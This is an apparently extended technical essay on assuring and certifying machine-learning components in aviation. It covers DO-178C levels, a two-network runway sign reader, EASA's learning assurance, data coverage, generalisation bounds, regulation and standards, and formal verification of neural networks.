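| Make high-level requirements comply with system requirements | Used one set of written requirements as both, and reviewed the images against it |
| Make high-level requirements accurate and consistent | Reviewed the written requirements and the images |
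| Trace high-level requirements to system requirements | Used the same single set, and reviewed the links from the images to it |
| Show that the object code complies with high-level requirements | Tested the network on a PC with simulated and real images |
| Show that the object code is robust | Tested it in poor light and poor visibility, and on objects with text that are not signs |
| Show that the object code is compatible with the target computer | Left out, because conventional tests would do |
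| Cover the high-level requirements with tests | Sorted test images into folders named after requirements, and reviewed the folders |

The network at first did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The team examined the failures and found too few training images for some conditions and inaccurate boxes in the automatic labels. It corrected both problems and repeated the cycle until the network passed. The final score on the simulated and real test images together exceeded 99 per cent.

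That score is weaker evidence than it looks. The team used failures in testing to decide what to fix, so the network would probably do somewhat worse on fresh images. The score is the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs, so false alarms do not lower it, although the robustness tests would catch some of them. There were also only 50 real images. Even if the network had found the sign in all of them, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, counting each image as one independent trial, and the requirement allows less than 5 per cent. The team also planned to use the real images for further training after the tests, and a network trained on them would need new ones for its own test.

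For Level C and above, the study leaves open what should replace structural coverage and the verification of low-level requirements. It lists four candidates: coverage measures designed for networks, tests built from simulated scenarios, a monitor that detects unusual activity inside the network, and two dissimilar networks that check each other.

### Two networks at Level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues developed the last of these ideas for the version of the system that can brake the aircraft. If a function fails dangerously only when two independent components fail together, an established technique lets each component have a lower level than the function as a whole. They therefore claim Level C for a system made of two Level D networks and a safety monitor.

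The team kept the YOLOv2 network and added a second, Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain a sign and then examines each one. A different person built it, in Python instead of MATLAB, and its main part has 50 layers, compared with 19 in YOLOv2. The team trained it on images from another flight simulator, X-Plane, because networks trained on the same data could learn the same mistakes. The two data sets were stored in separate repositories so that their images could not mix.

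The team also wrote explicit requirements for the data, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. The team tagged every image with the requirements that image met. A software tool then produced a matrix linking images to requirements and a chart of how many images covered each requirement. Reviewers checked the matrix by sampling.

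Such a chart can only be as complete as the list behind it. The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away, a requirement unchanged from the earlier study, but the data requirements list only distances from 10 to 16 metres. A data set could therefore cover every item on the list without containing any image of a sign 50 metres away.

In operation, the monitor passes on the YOLOv2 network's answer if the Faster R-CNN network gives the same class and a similar box, and otherwise marks the output as invalid. Similarity is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The average similarity was 0.66, about the value for two boxes 40 pixels wide with one shifted sideways by 8 pixels. The team set the minimum at 0.32, which would accept a shift of about 20 pixels, half the width of the sign. They chose this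 value so that the system would give a valid output more than 95 per cent of the time.

The Faster R-CNN network scored 100 per cent on its own test images. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for the box comparison, which cannot be right. The values lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.66, so their standard deviation can be at most 0.47.

The team analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds. It counted 14 as met directly and 4 as covered by tests of the networks instead of the final object code. It justified the other 5 by the two-network architecture. One of these is an analysis of how software components depend on each other, and the team states in its table that conventional methods would work for it but that it did not apply them. The remaining 4 are the identification of derived low-level requirements, traceability, test coverage of low-level requirements, and statement coverage.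 A network cannot supply useful evidence for these 4, and the case for Level C depends on the second network making up for the missing evidence.

### How often both networks fail together

Suppose that each network misses 1 sign in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign once in 10,000. If they are not, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the miss rate of each network and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for networks that always miss the same signs.

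| Correlation | Both miss | Roughly once in | Exactly one misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 10,000 signs | 1.98% |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 5,000 signs | 1.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 920 signs | 1.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.307% | 330 signs | 1.39% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 signs | 0% |

A correlation of 0.01 is enough to double the rate of joint misses, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it eleven times higher.

Correlations like these can arise without any shared code or data. Suppose that 2 per cent of images have a low sun behind the sign, and that each network misses 40 per cent of the signs in those images and 0.2 per cent in all others. Each network still misses about 1 sign in 100 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of image, the two networks miss the same sign about 1 time in 310, because the same images are hard for both.

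The monitor cannot detect when both networks miss a sign, because their outputs agree. It also cannot detect when both misclassify a sign, because with only two classes they must give the same wrong answer. If both classify a red "no entry" sign as yellow, the system will not brake. As the correlation rises, the networks disagree less often, so the system gives a valid output more often, as the last column of the table shows. A team that tunes its monitor for availability, as this one did, could therefore mistake a shared weakness for good performance.

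A team would measure the correlation by running both networks on the same labelled images and counting how often each misses alone and how often both miss. The study does not report these counts. Dmitriev and colleagues instead cite the smooth spread in the box comparison as evidence that the networks are dissimilar, but this only shows that they draw boxes differently around the signs they find. The Faster R-CNN network's perfect score can't show whether the networks' errors are correlated either, because a test set on which one network makes no errors contains no joint errors.

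The missing measurement would not need a huge test. With miss rates of 1 in 100, 3,000 signs should produce an average of 0.3 joint misses if the networks' misses are independent, and about 9 if their correlation is 0.3. The FlightGear set-up could generate 3,000 labelled images in under two hours, but they would reveal only the weaknesses the networks share in simulation. A credible figure for real airports would require thousands of real images.

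### What compliance at a low level is worth

Critics can object that Level D requires so little that meeting it provides hardly any evidence about the network. Supporters can accept this, because a low level means that safety depends little on the software. The pilot is looking at the sign and controls the aircraft. This reply holds as long as pilots keep reading the signs. If they come to rely on the voice, a missed sign is no longer minor and the safety assessors have chosen the wrong level, however well the software team did its work.

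A network's known error rate also creates a difficulty that ordinary Level D software does not have. If an aircraft passes ten signs in an hour's flight, a reader that misses 1 in 100 will miss one about every ten hours. The allowed rate for minor failure conditions is about one in a thousand hours. The safety assessors would have to argue that a single missed announcement has no safety effect, and that only something worse, such as a run of wrong announcements, counts as a minor failure. They could probably make that argument for a system that only assists the pilot.

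A more technical objection is to treating the network as low-level requirements. DO-178C has another category, the parameter data item, for files such as configuration tables that change what a program does without changing its code, and a file of weights seems to fit it. Even at Level D, the developer must show that such a file is correct and complete, which includes verifying all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they keep the weights out of that category. They can reply that they follow common practice for software built from models. But the choice of category determines whether a network can meet Level D at all, and an authority might choose differently.

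*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) objects that DO-178C lacks the adaptability that data-driven, evolving systems need. This matters for a manufacturer that wants to retrain its product every few months, because it must verify each new set of weights as a new version. Dmitriev and colleagues have in mind frozen networks, which change no more often than other software, so the objection matters less for their proposal.

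At Level C, the weak point is whether the two networks are different enough. They have different designs, data and programmers, but they receive images from the same camera and their data sets follow the same list of conditions. A dirty lens or a condition missing from the list would affect both. Supporters can reasonably reply that EASA does not ask for the evidence that the architecture replaces, even in its guidance for learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues compared that guidance with their 23 objectives and found no counterpart to the four that a network cannot usefully meet. They also found that DO-178C's model-based supplement requires a check that the test procedures themselves are correct, which EASA's guidance lacks. These findings support using the existing standards, but they do not show that a second network can adequately replace the missing evidence.

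The approach has gone no further than Level C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds selected applications compatible with conventional assurance up to that level, and cites the sign reader as one of them. It also cites a review of certification methods that found no single method sufficient at every level. Dmitriev and colleagues left for future work the version that steers an autonomous aircraft, at Level B or A. In that version, there is no pilot who also reads the signs, and the aircraft's safety depends directly on what the networks have learned.

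## The view that data and training need their own assurance

Developers who apply DO-178C at Level D mostly avoid explaining how a network came to behave as it does. EASA and many manufacturers think developers must explain this before they use networks for more important functions. They argue that a network's behaviour comes from its data and training, so developers should plan, document and check both as strictly as they now check requirements and code.

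EASA calls the assurance of data and training "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a definition that applies development assurance to the learning process and also requires the trained component to perform at the specified level, generalise and be robust. The main difference from conventional development assurance is that developers also measure how often the network is wrong and pass the figure to the safety assessors.

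### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, and up the right side through tests of the code, the components and the whole system. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight systems, turned the V into a W for neural networks. The team works down from requirements to data and training, and up to a test of the trained network. It then goes down again to convert the network into a program for the aircraft's computer, and up to test that program. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) follows this outline and sets objectives for each step.

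A hypothetical camera system marks the runway on a cockpit display during the approach. Its developers begin with ordinary requirements for what the network must do, how well and how quickly. They then define the operational design domain (ODD) as a list of parameters with a range for each, such as visibility, time of day, distance and class of runway. Some parameters come from the camera, such as contrast or blur from vibration.

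EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and "ODD" for those of the learned component alone. The ODD is often narrower. For example, the display might stay on in heavy snow even though the team designed the network only for light snow. The system therefore has to detect when conditions leave the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that car makers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle.

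Experts must review the parameters and ranges against the functional requirements. Such a review should have caught the mismatch between the distances in the second sign reader's system requirements and those in its data requirements.

The team next writes requirements for the data, covering accuracy, resolution, labelling, origin, protection against corruption, and how complete and representative each data set must be. When the team collects images, EASA expects it to look for errors introduced by the collection. For example, the camera that took the training images may differ from the one on the aircraft, or somebody may have deleted unusual but genuine images as outliers. Labels need particular care because they define the right answer. If 2 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, even a perfect network will appear to fail on about 2 per cent of the images.

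Finally, the team divides the images into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate networks, and the test set to evaluate the network it chose.

### Counting images in each part of the domain

EASA suggests checking whether a data set is complete by dividing each ODD parameter into bands, which splits the domain into cells, and counting the images in each cell. The runway team might require at least 3,000 images for every combination of visibility and runway class. A precision runway has instrument guidance for both direction and height, a non-precision runway has less guidance, and on a visual runway pilots land by sight.

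| Visibility | Precision | Non-precision | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 km | 41,200 | 18,900 | 12,300 |
| 5 to 10 km | 15,700 | 6,400 | 3,800 |
| 1.5 to 5 km | 7,100 | 3,200 | **0** |

The team has 108,600 images, but none for the cell that covers low visibility. Pilots flying by sight normally need about 5 kilometres of visibility and may fly with less only in some cases, so ordinary flights provide hardly any low-visibility images. The network's test score would not reveal the gap, because a test set taken from the same recordings would have it too.

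The team could narrow the ODD to exclude visual runways in poor visibility. To keep them, it needs images for that cell. Suppose it makes five approaches to each of six visual runways on hazy days and keeps 50 images from each approach, or 1,500 in all. It then adds artificial haze to 2,000 clear images, bringing the total to 3,500. EASA prefers real images for testing, so the team reserves the 500 real images from two of the runways for the test set and uses the rest for training and validation.

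A camera that takes 25 images a second can produce the required 3,000 in a single two-minute approach, filling the cell with images of one runway on one afternoon. The requirement should therefore also set a minimum number of approaches and runways. The same problem affects the test set's independence. EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other two sets, but two images taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart are different data points that show practically the same thing. Putting all images of a runway in the same set avoids this.

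Counting also becomes impractical as parameters are added. Eight parameters with five bands each produce 390,625 cells, and putting 3,000 images in every cell would take more than a billion images. EASA's check on the trained network's performance has to cover all pairs of parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 700 combinations in all. Every image counts towards all 28 pairs, so 75,000 well-chosen images could put 3,000 in each combination. But a data set that covers every pair can still have no image that combines low sun, a wet runway and worn markings.

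A data set must also be representative, meaning that conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in service. This conflicts with filling rare cells. Suppose that 2 per cent of approaches are in fog, and that the network misses 8 per cent of runways in fog and 0.5 per cent otherwise. In service it will miss 0.65 per cent overall, but on a test set with equal numbers of foggy and clear images it will miss 4.25 per cent. The team can correct for this by weighting the results, if it knows how common fog is. The safety assessors also need the separate figure for fog, because the overall figure understates the risk to a crew landing in fog.

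EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet these objectives. The safety consultancy Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work. They studied whether data sets are representative and whether networks generalise and are robust, and proposed a development pipeline for putting the W-shaped process into practice. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the final report.

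According to EASA's concept paper, MLEAP found that developers have to judge the completeness of data case by case, using several methods and usually a great deal of expert work. One method plots images as points in two or three dimensions, and a person looks for clusters and empty areas. Another identifies parts of the data so complex that they probably need more examples, and a third measures how similar two data sets are. An empty area may represent a condition missing from the data or one that never occurs, so someone who knows about runways has to decide which.

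### Training and the first round of tests

Before training starts, the team records its choices of network, loss, starting weights, software and computers, and the results it expects. EASA requires a link between the loss and the performance that matters, because lowering the loss may not reduce the number of missed runways. The team must also confirm that the network will not learn in service, since EASA does not currently accept systems that do.

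A network that is too simple makes the same mistakes however many examples it is trained on, which statisticians call bias. If the network is too flexible, it fits the peculiarities of its training images, and training it on different images produces a different network. This is called variance. The team estimates both and looks for a balance between them. It also repeats the training with some images replaced, a few labels deliberately made wrong, or different starting weights. If these changes produce a noticeably different network, the good result may have been luck.

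The team then evaluates the chosen network on the test set, which contains images not used in its training. It also tests the network with small disturbances such as sensor noise, fog, snow, conditions outside the ODD, and images designed to deceive it. If the team changes the data or the training after a poor result, as Dmitriev and colleagues did with their first sign reader, EASA warns that the old test set may no longer be valid.

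### Conversion and the second round of tests

A trained network contains parts the aircraft does not need, such as those that calculate how to adjust the weights. The team removes them, translates the rest into a format the aircraft's computer can use, and may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If a change could alter the network's behaviour, the team has to treat it as part of training and test its effect there. DO-178C applies to the resulting program. Graphics processors run calculations in parallel, and these can interfere with each other in complex ways. Existing guidance for aircraft hardware does not fully cover these processors, and EASA expects to need specific guidance for them.

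The team now reruns the test set and has to explain any differences from the first results. It repeats the tests for disturbances and bad weather, then tests the network on the aircraft's computer and with the real camera.

EASA calls the last step below system level "verification of verification". The team reconsiders whether the ODD was right, rechecks all three data sets against their requirements, and confirms that the test set is sufficiently complete and representative of the ODD. It also checks that its test procedures were correct and covered every requirement. EASA requires quality assurance over the whole process, with a degree of independence set by the assurance level. Configuration management must also cover the data sets and the tools that transformed them.

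### What a generalisation bound says

Among EASA's objectives is a "quantifiable" generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a network will do in service than it did in development. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two error rates:

gap = | error in service − error on the training data |

Nobody can know the error in service beforehand, so a bound takes the form

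P(gap < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*

where *ε* is the largest gap the team will tolerate and *δ* is the chance that an unlucky set of training data makes the statement false. A classic result by Vapnik and Chervonenkis leads to a bound of the form

*ε* = √[ ( *d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*) ) / *n* ]

where *n* is the number of training examples. The number *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points on a sheet of paper but not for any four, so their VC dimension is 3.

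The table shows the bound for *δ* = 0.05. A small vision network could easily have a VC dimension of a million.

| Model | VC dimension | Training examples | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 10,000 | 5.4 |
| Network | 1 million | 1 million | 83 |
| Network | 1 million | 10 million | 55 |
| Network | 1 million | 124 billion | 1 |

If the network made no errors on a million training images, the bound would guarantee only that it makes errors on fewer than 83 per cent of images in service. The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst network that training could have chosen from the family. Real networks usually do far better, but the formula does not take account of the reasons. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it allows for tighter ones in future.

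In the meantime, EASA allows bounds calculated from the test set. These do not depend on the size of the network, because the team fixes the weights before using the test images. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the error in service exceeds the error on *n* test images by less than √[ln(20)/(2*n*)]. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

Both kinds of bound assume that the images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the flights. They also describe only the average error rate, so they don't replace checking each cell. If one approach in a thousand is to a visual runway in poor visibility, the network could fail on every such approach and raise its overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

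### EASA's papers and the AI Act

Issue 02 is guidance and has no legal force of its own, but EASA can refer to it in the documents that settle how a particular project will meet the rules. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1 AI) and systems that share work with them (Level 2 AI). These levels describe the relationship between person and machine and are separate from assurance levels. According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), the agency published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It adds Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, where people may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. The consultation that EASA announced with the proposal ended on 12 August 2026.

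EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. It published a first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rules on Issue 02. The draft contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will connect these to the rules for particular parts of aviation. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that it was still to come as of 10 September 2026. Comments on the first had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its replies.

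EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the authorities must take these requirements into account when they write aviation rules about AI. The Act does not impose the requirements directly on aircraft makers.

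The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but many of its duties start later. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the Act and the aviation regulation. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The timing for aviation will depend more on when EASA finishes its own rules.

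By contrast, the FAA first agrees with individual applicants on the necessary evidence and expects general standards to follow from that experience, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The agency keeps existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives don't specify how developers should meet them, but ED-324/ARP6983 should explain much of this. The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. It includes the data processing because an error there can make a good model fail, for example if a program crops an image incorrectly before passing it to a network. Developers treat the constituent as a single item for assurance, whether they build it in software, hardware or both. Learning assurance applies within the constituent, and aircraft-level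 standards still apply outside it.

As SAE International and EUROCAE presented it in August 2025, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Like EASA's guidance, it goes no higher than Level C. It also excludes information security and human factors.

The standard, ED-324, is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists ED-324 as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and an expected date of June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases.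 An applicant who wants to use learning assurance today therefore has objectives from EASA and a draft method from industry, but no finished standard that an authority has accepted.

### Cars and industrial equipment

Car makers had to deal with some of these problems before neural networks became common. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a camera may work as its makers intended and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that a vehicle causes without any fault, either because its intended design is not good enough for the situation or because a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way.

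Engineers using ISO 21448 look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that could expose a weakness. They redesign the function or restrict its use to deal with the dangerous scenarios they know about, and search for others through road tests and simulation. They can release the vehicle once they have shown that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep watching for new scenarios afterwards. The approach suits neural networks because it treats a wrong answer in unusual conditions as a safety problem even when nothing has broken.

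ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cover what is specific to AI in road vehicles. It defines a separate life cycle for data sets, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance. It also calls for an argument that the AI component is safe enough for its use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

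For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sets out the three technology classes that the third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt. It also grades AI by use, from a direct part in a safety function to complete separation from it. For class II, where existing standards are not enough, developers identify the properties they need at three stages (acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs) and choose methods to demonstrate them. These stages roughly match the middle of EASA's W. A technical report cannot set requirements, so its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to do so.

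### Reinforcement learning and language models

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, guided by a score called the reward. It produces its own examples as it acts, so there is no fixed set of labelled data to check for gaps. The team would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead. For example, a network learning to land an aircraft in a simulator without crosswinds will have no experience of them, however many landings it practises.

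Neither Issue 02 nor the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 covers reinforcement learning. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Proposed Issue 03 includes reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The joint committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue of its standard, and EUROCAE expects an analysis by June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

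Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are further from approval. EASA includes them in its long-term plans and held a research session on them in September 2026, but Issue 02 sets no objectives designed for them. They would be difficult to approve under its rules for ready-made models. A developer who buys a trained model may rely on the supplier's documents for many of the training objectives. If the documents are inadequate, the developer must meet these objectives directly, which is hardly possible without the training data. The developer must also analyse the model's unneeded functions and prepare to deactivate them. A language model that can summarise a weather report can also write poetry, but it has no separate part for poetry that the developer could deactivate.

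The documents for cars and industry define their scope more by hazard or by the available methods than by how a network learned. Under TR 5469, a language model that controlled a safety function would probably fall into class III, for which nobody yet knows adequate methods.

### What the objectives leave to judgement

Learning assurance can find faults that code coverage misses. The two-unit network described earlier gave no warning between 10 and 14 metres left of the centreline because its training data had no examples there. If its developers had counted examples in bands 2 metres wide, they would have found two empty bands. But a single band from 10 to 20 metres would have included the examples beyond 14 metres, so the data would have looked complete. The developers have to choose the width of the bands before they know where the network will fail.

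Developers also have to choose the ODD's parameters. They can list visibility and time of day, but EASA acknowledges that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". If the network has learned to find runways partly by the grass around them, an ODD with no parameter for surroundings will not reveal that the data lacks desert airports. Werner and colleagues found that EASA gives little guidance on defining an ODD and proposed their own method. For a collision avoidance system, it produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. Competent teams can therefore write different ODDs for the same function and reach different conclusions about what data is complete.

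EASA asks for acceptable levels of bias, variance, stability and robustness, but it also leaves the applicant to propose and justify those levels. Supporters can reply that ordinary software depends on judgement too, since DO-178C does not tell engineers which requirements to write. Learning assurance at least makes the choices visible, so an authority can dispute the width of a band or a minimum number of images. This is a good reply, but learning assurance lacks the service experience that supports DO-178C.

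Accordingly, EASA excludes Levels A and B. It also allows unsupervised learning only at Level D for now, because generalisation is harder to show without labels. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a learned component cannot get a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. This seems to make it difficult to apply Dmitriev and colleagues' plan to build a Level C function from two Level D networks.

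Meeting every objective does not answer Cofer's central question of whether training has introduced unintended behaviour. EASA considers mathematical proof a promising way to check robustness, but current methods appear to work only in small regions around particular inputs.

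## The view that the network should be proved correct or guarded

Learning assurance concentrates on how developers made a network. Other engineers focus more on the finished network, which is a fixed formula that anyone can analyse, whatever data produced it. Some want a mathematical proof that the formula gives acceptable answers for every input in a specified range. Others expect the network to be wrong sometimes and guard it with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network in operation and triggers a safe fallback if it detects a problem.

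Aviation software standards already allow for proof. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal methods, or mathematically rigorous analysis, in place of some reviews and tests. The draft standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, also covers formal methods. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) presents a video on the subject by Cofer and Steve Beland of Boeing.

### Proving a property by hand

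Engineers try to prove properties of the form "for every input in region X, the output lies in Y". A test checks one input in X, while a proof covers all of them, including those nobody thought to test.

The two-unit network described earlier is small enough to work through on paper. Its input *x* is the aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the runway centreline, and the warning sounds if this score is above zero:

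score(*x*) = max(0, *x* − 10) + max(0, −*x* − 14)

The simplest method uses interval bounds. The engineer takes the lowest and highest values of the input and works out the lowest and highest values that each unit can produce. Suppose the property is that the warning sounds at every position from 20 to 50 metres right. Over that range *x* − 10 lies between 10 and 40, and so does the output of unit 1. For unit 2, −*x* − 14 lies between −64 and −34, so its output is 0. The score therefore lies between 10 and 40, and because it is always above zero, the property is proved.

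Now suppose that a louder alarm sounds when the score exceeds 12, and that it must never sound within 20 metres of the centreline. This property is true, because the highest score in that range is 10, at 20 metres right. But interval bounds give 0 to 10 for unit 1 and 0 to 6 for unit 2, and adding them gives a score of up to 16. The score can't actually reach 16, because unit 1 is highest when the aircraft is 20 metres to the right and unit 2 is highest when it is 20 metres to the left. The engineer can solve the problem by splitting the range in two.

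| Range of *x* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Never above 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to 20 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 16 | not proved |
| −20 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 | proved |
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 to 10 | proved |

Verification programs split ranges automatically, a technique called branch and bound. Many replace the fixed limits with straight-line functions of the input, which preserve the fact that one unit falls as the other rises. The programs also search for counterexamples. If an engineer asked whether the warning sounds at every position more than 10 metres left, the program would quickly return a position where it does not, such as 12 metres left. Full MC/DC missed this fault. The engineer can find it this way only if the requirement includes numbers.

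### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, because a network with *n* units can require up to 2ⁿ separate cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Specialised tools at the time could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues tried their method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. The networks take in the speeds and courses of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and output either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn.

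Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It combines the network's formula with the negation of the desired property and looks for values that satisfy both. Any such values are a counterexample, and if Reluplex establishes that none exist, the property is true. During the search, it lets a unit temporarily have an output that does not match its input, then corrects these mismatches step by step. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to, and it can ignore many units.

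With this method, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. No number of simulated encounters could have proved either property for every situation it covers. But these properties cover only some of the situations the system handles, so a network could satisfy them and still give poor advice elsewhere.

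### What verification programs could do in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark of 186 problems, some of which originally took days or never finished. At the 2026 verification competition, three programs solved all 186 with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 programs on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), finding a proof for 1,982 and a counterexample for 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems came from one collection of very small networks, and the winner solved all of those. Without that collection, its rate is 91 per cent. The table gives the winner's results on some of the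 other collections.

| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
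| Classifying photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The winner settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks, which makes them harder to bound. The size of the input region also matters, since some of the problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change.

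The aircraft parts benchmark, from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, is probably the closest to a certification project. Its networks estimate how long a part such as a bearing will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within certain limits, and others require it to move in the right direction as a reading changes. An engineer could take properties like these almost directly from a written requirement.

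Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. One benchmark uses six such networks, four of which sort small colour photographs into ten classes. Two of the four were trained to resist changes of up to 2 brightness levels in 255, and they classify 84 and 85 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is correct and stable for only 66 and 60 per cent. For the other two, trained to resist changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy is about 57 per cent and the proved share about 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of the same photographs correctly.

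Verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such result. When two programs disagree, the organisers side with the one that claims a violation if its counterexample is valid. A false claim of proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark is a poor check on whether those proofs are right because its designers had already removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample.

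An authority would require tool qualification before it relied on such a program. Vibecheck, the second-placed program, gave no incorrect results in the main track, but its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months, so they could hardly present the usual evidence of how it was designed and reviewed. Several research groups are working on verifiers that write out each proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Developers could then qualify only the simpler program. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

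### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verification methods treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds after each step, and the order of the steps can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. A computer working from left to right in standard double precision gets 0, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If it subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1, it gets 1. In single precision, which many networks use, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

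A proof about the exact formula may therefore be false for the program on the aircraft. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs for which a verifier's claims were wrong for this reason. Some verifiers now allow for rounding, but Szász and colleagues point out that these generally do so to bound the exact result. Szász and colleagues built networks to behave differently on particular computers, and every verifier they tested failed on them.

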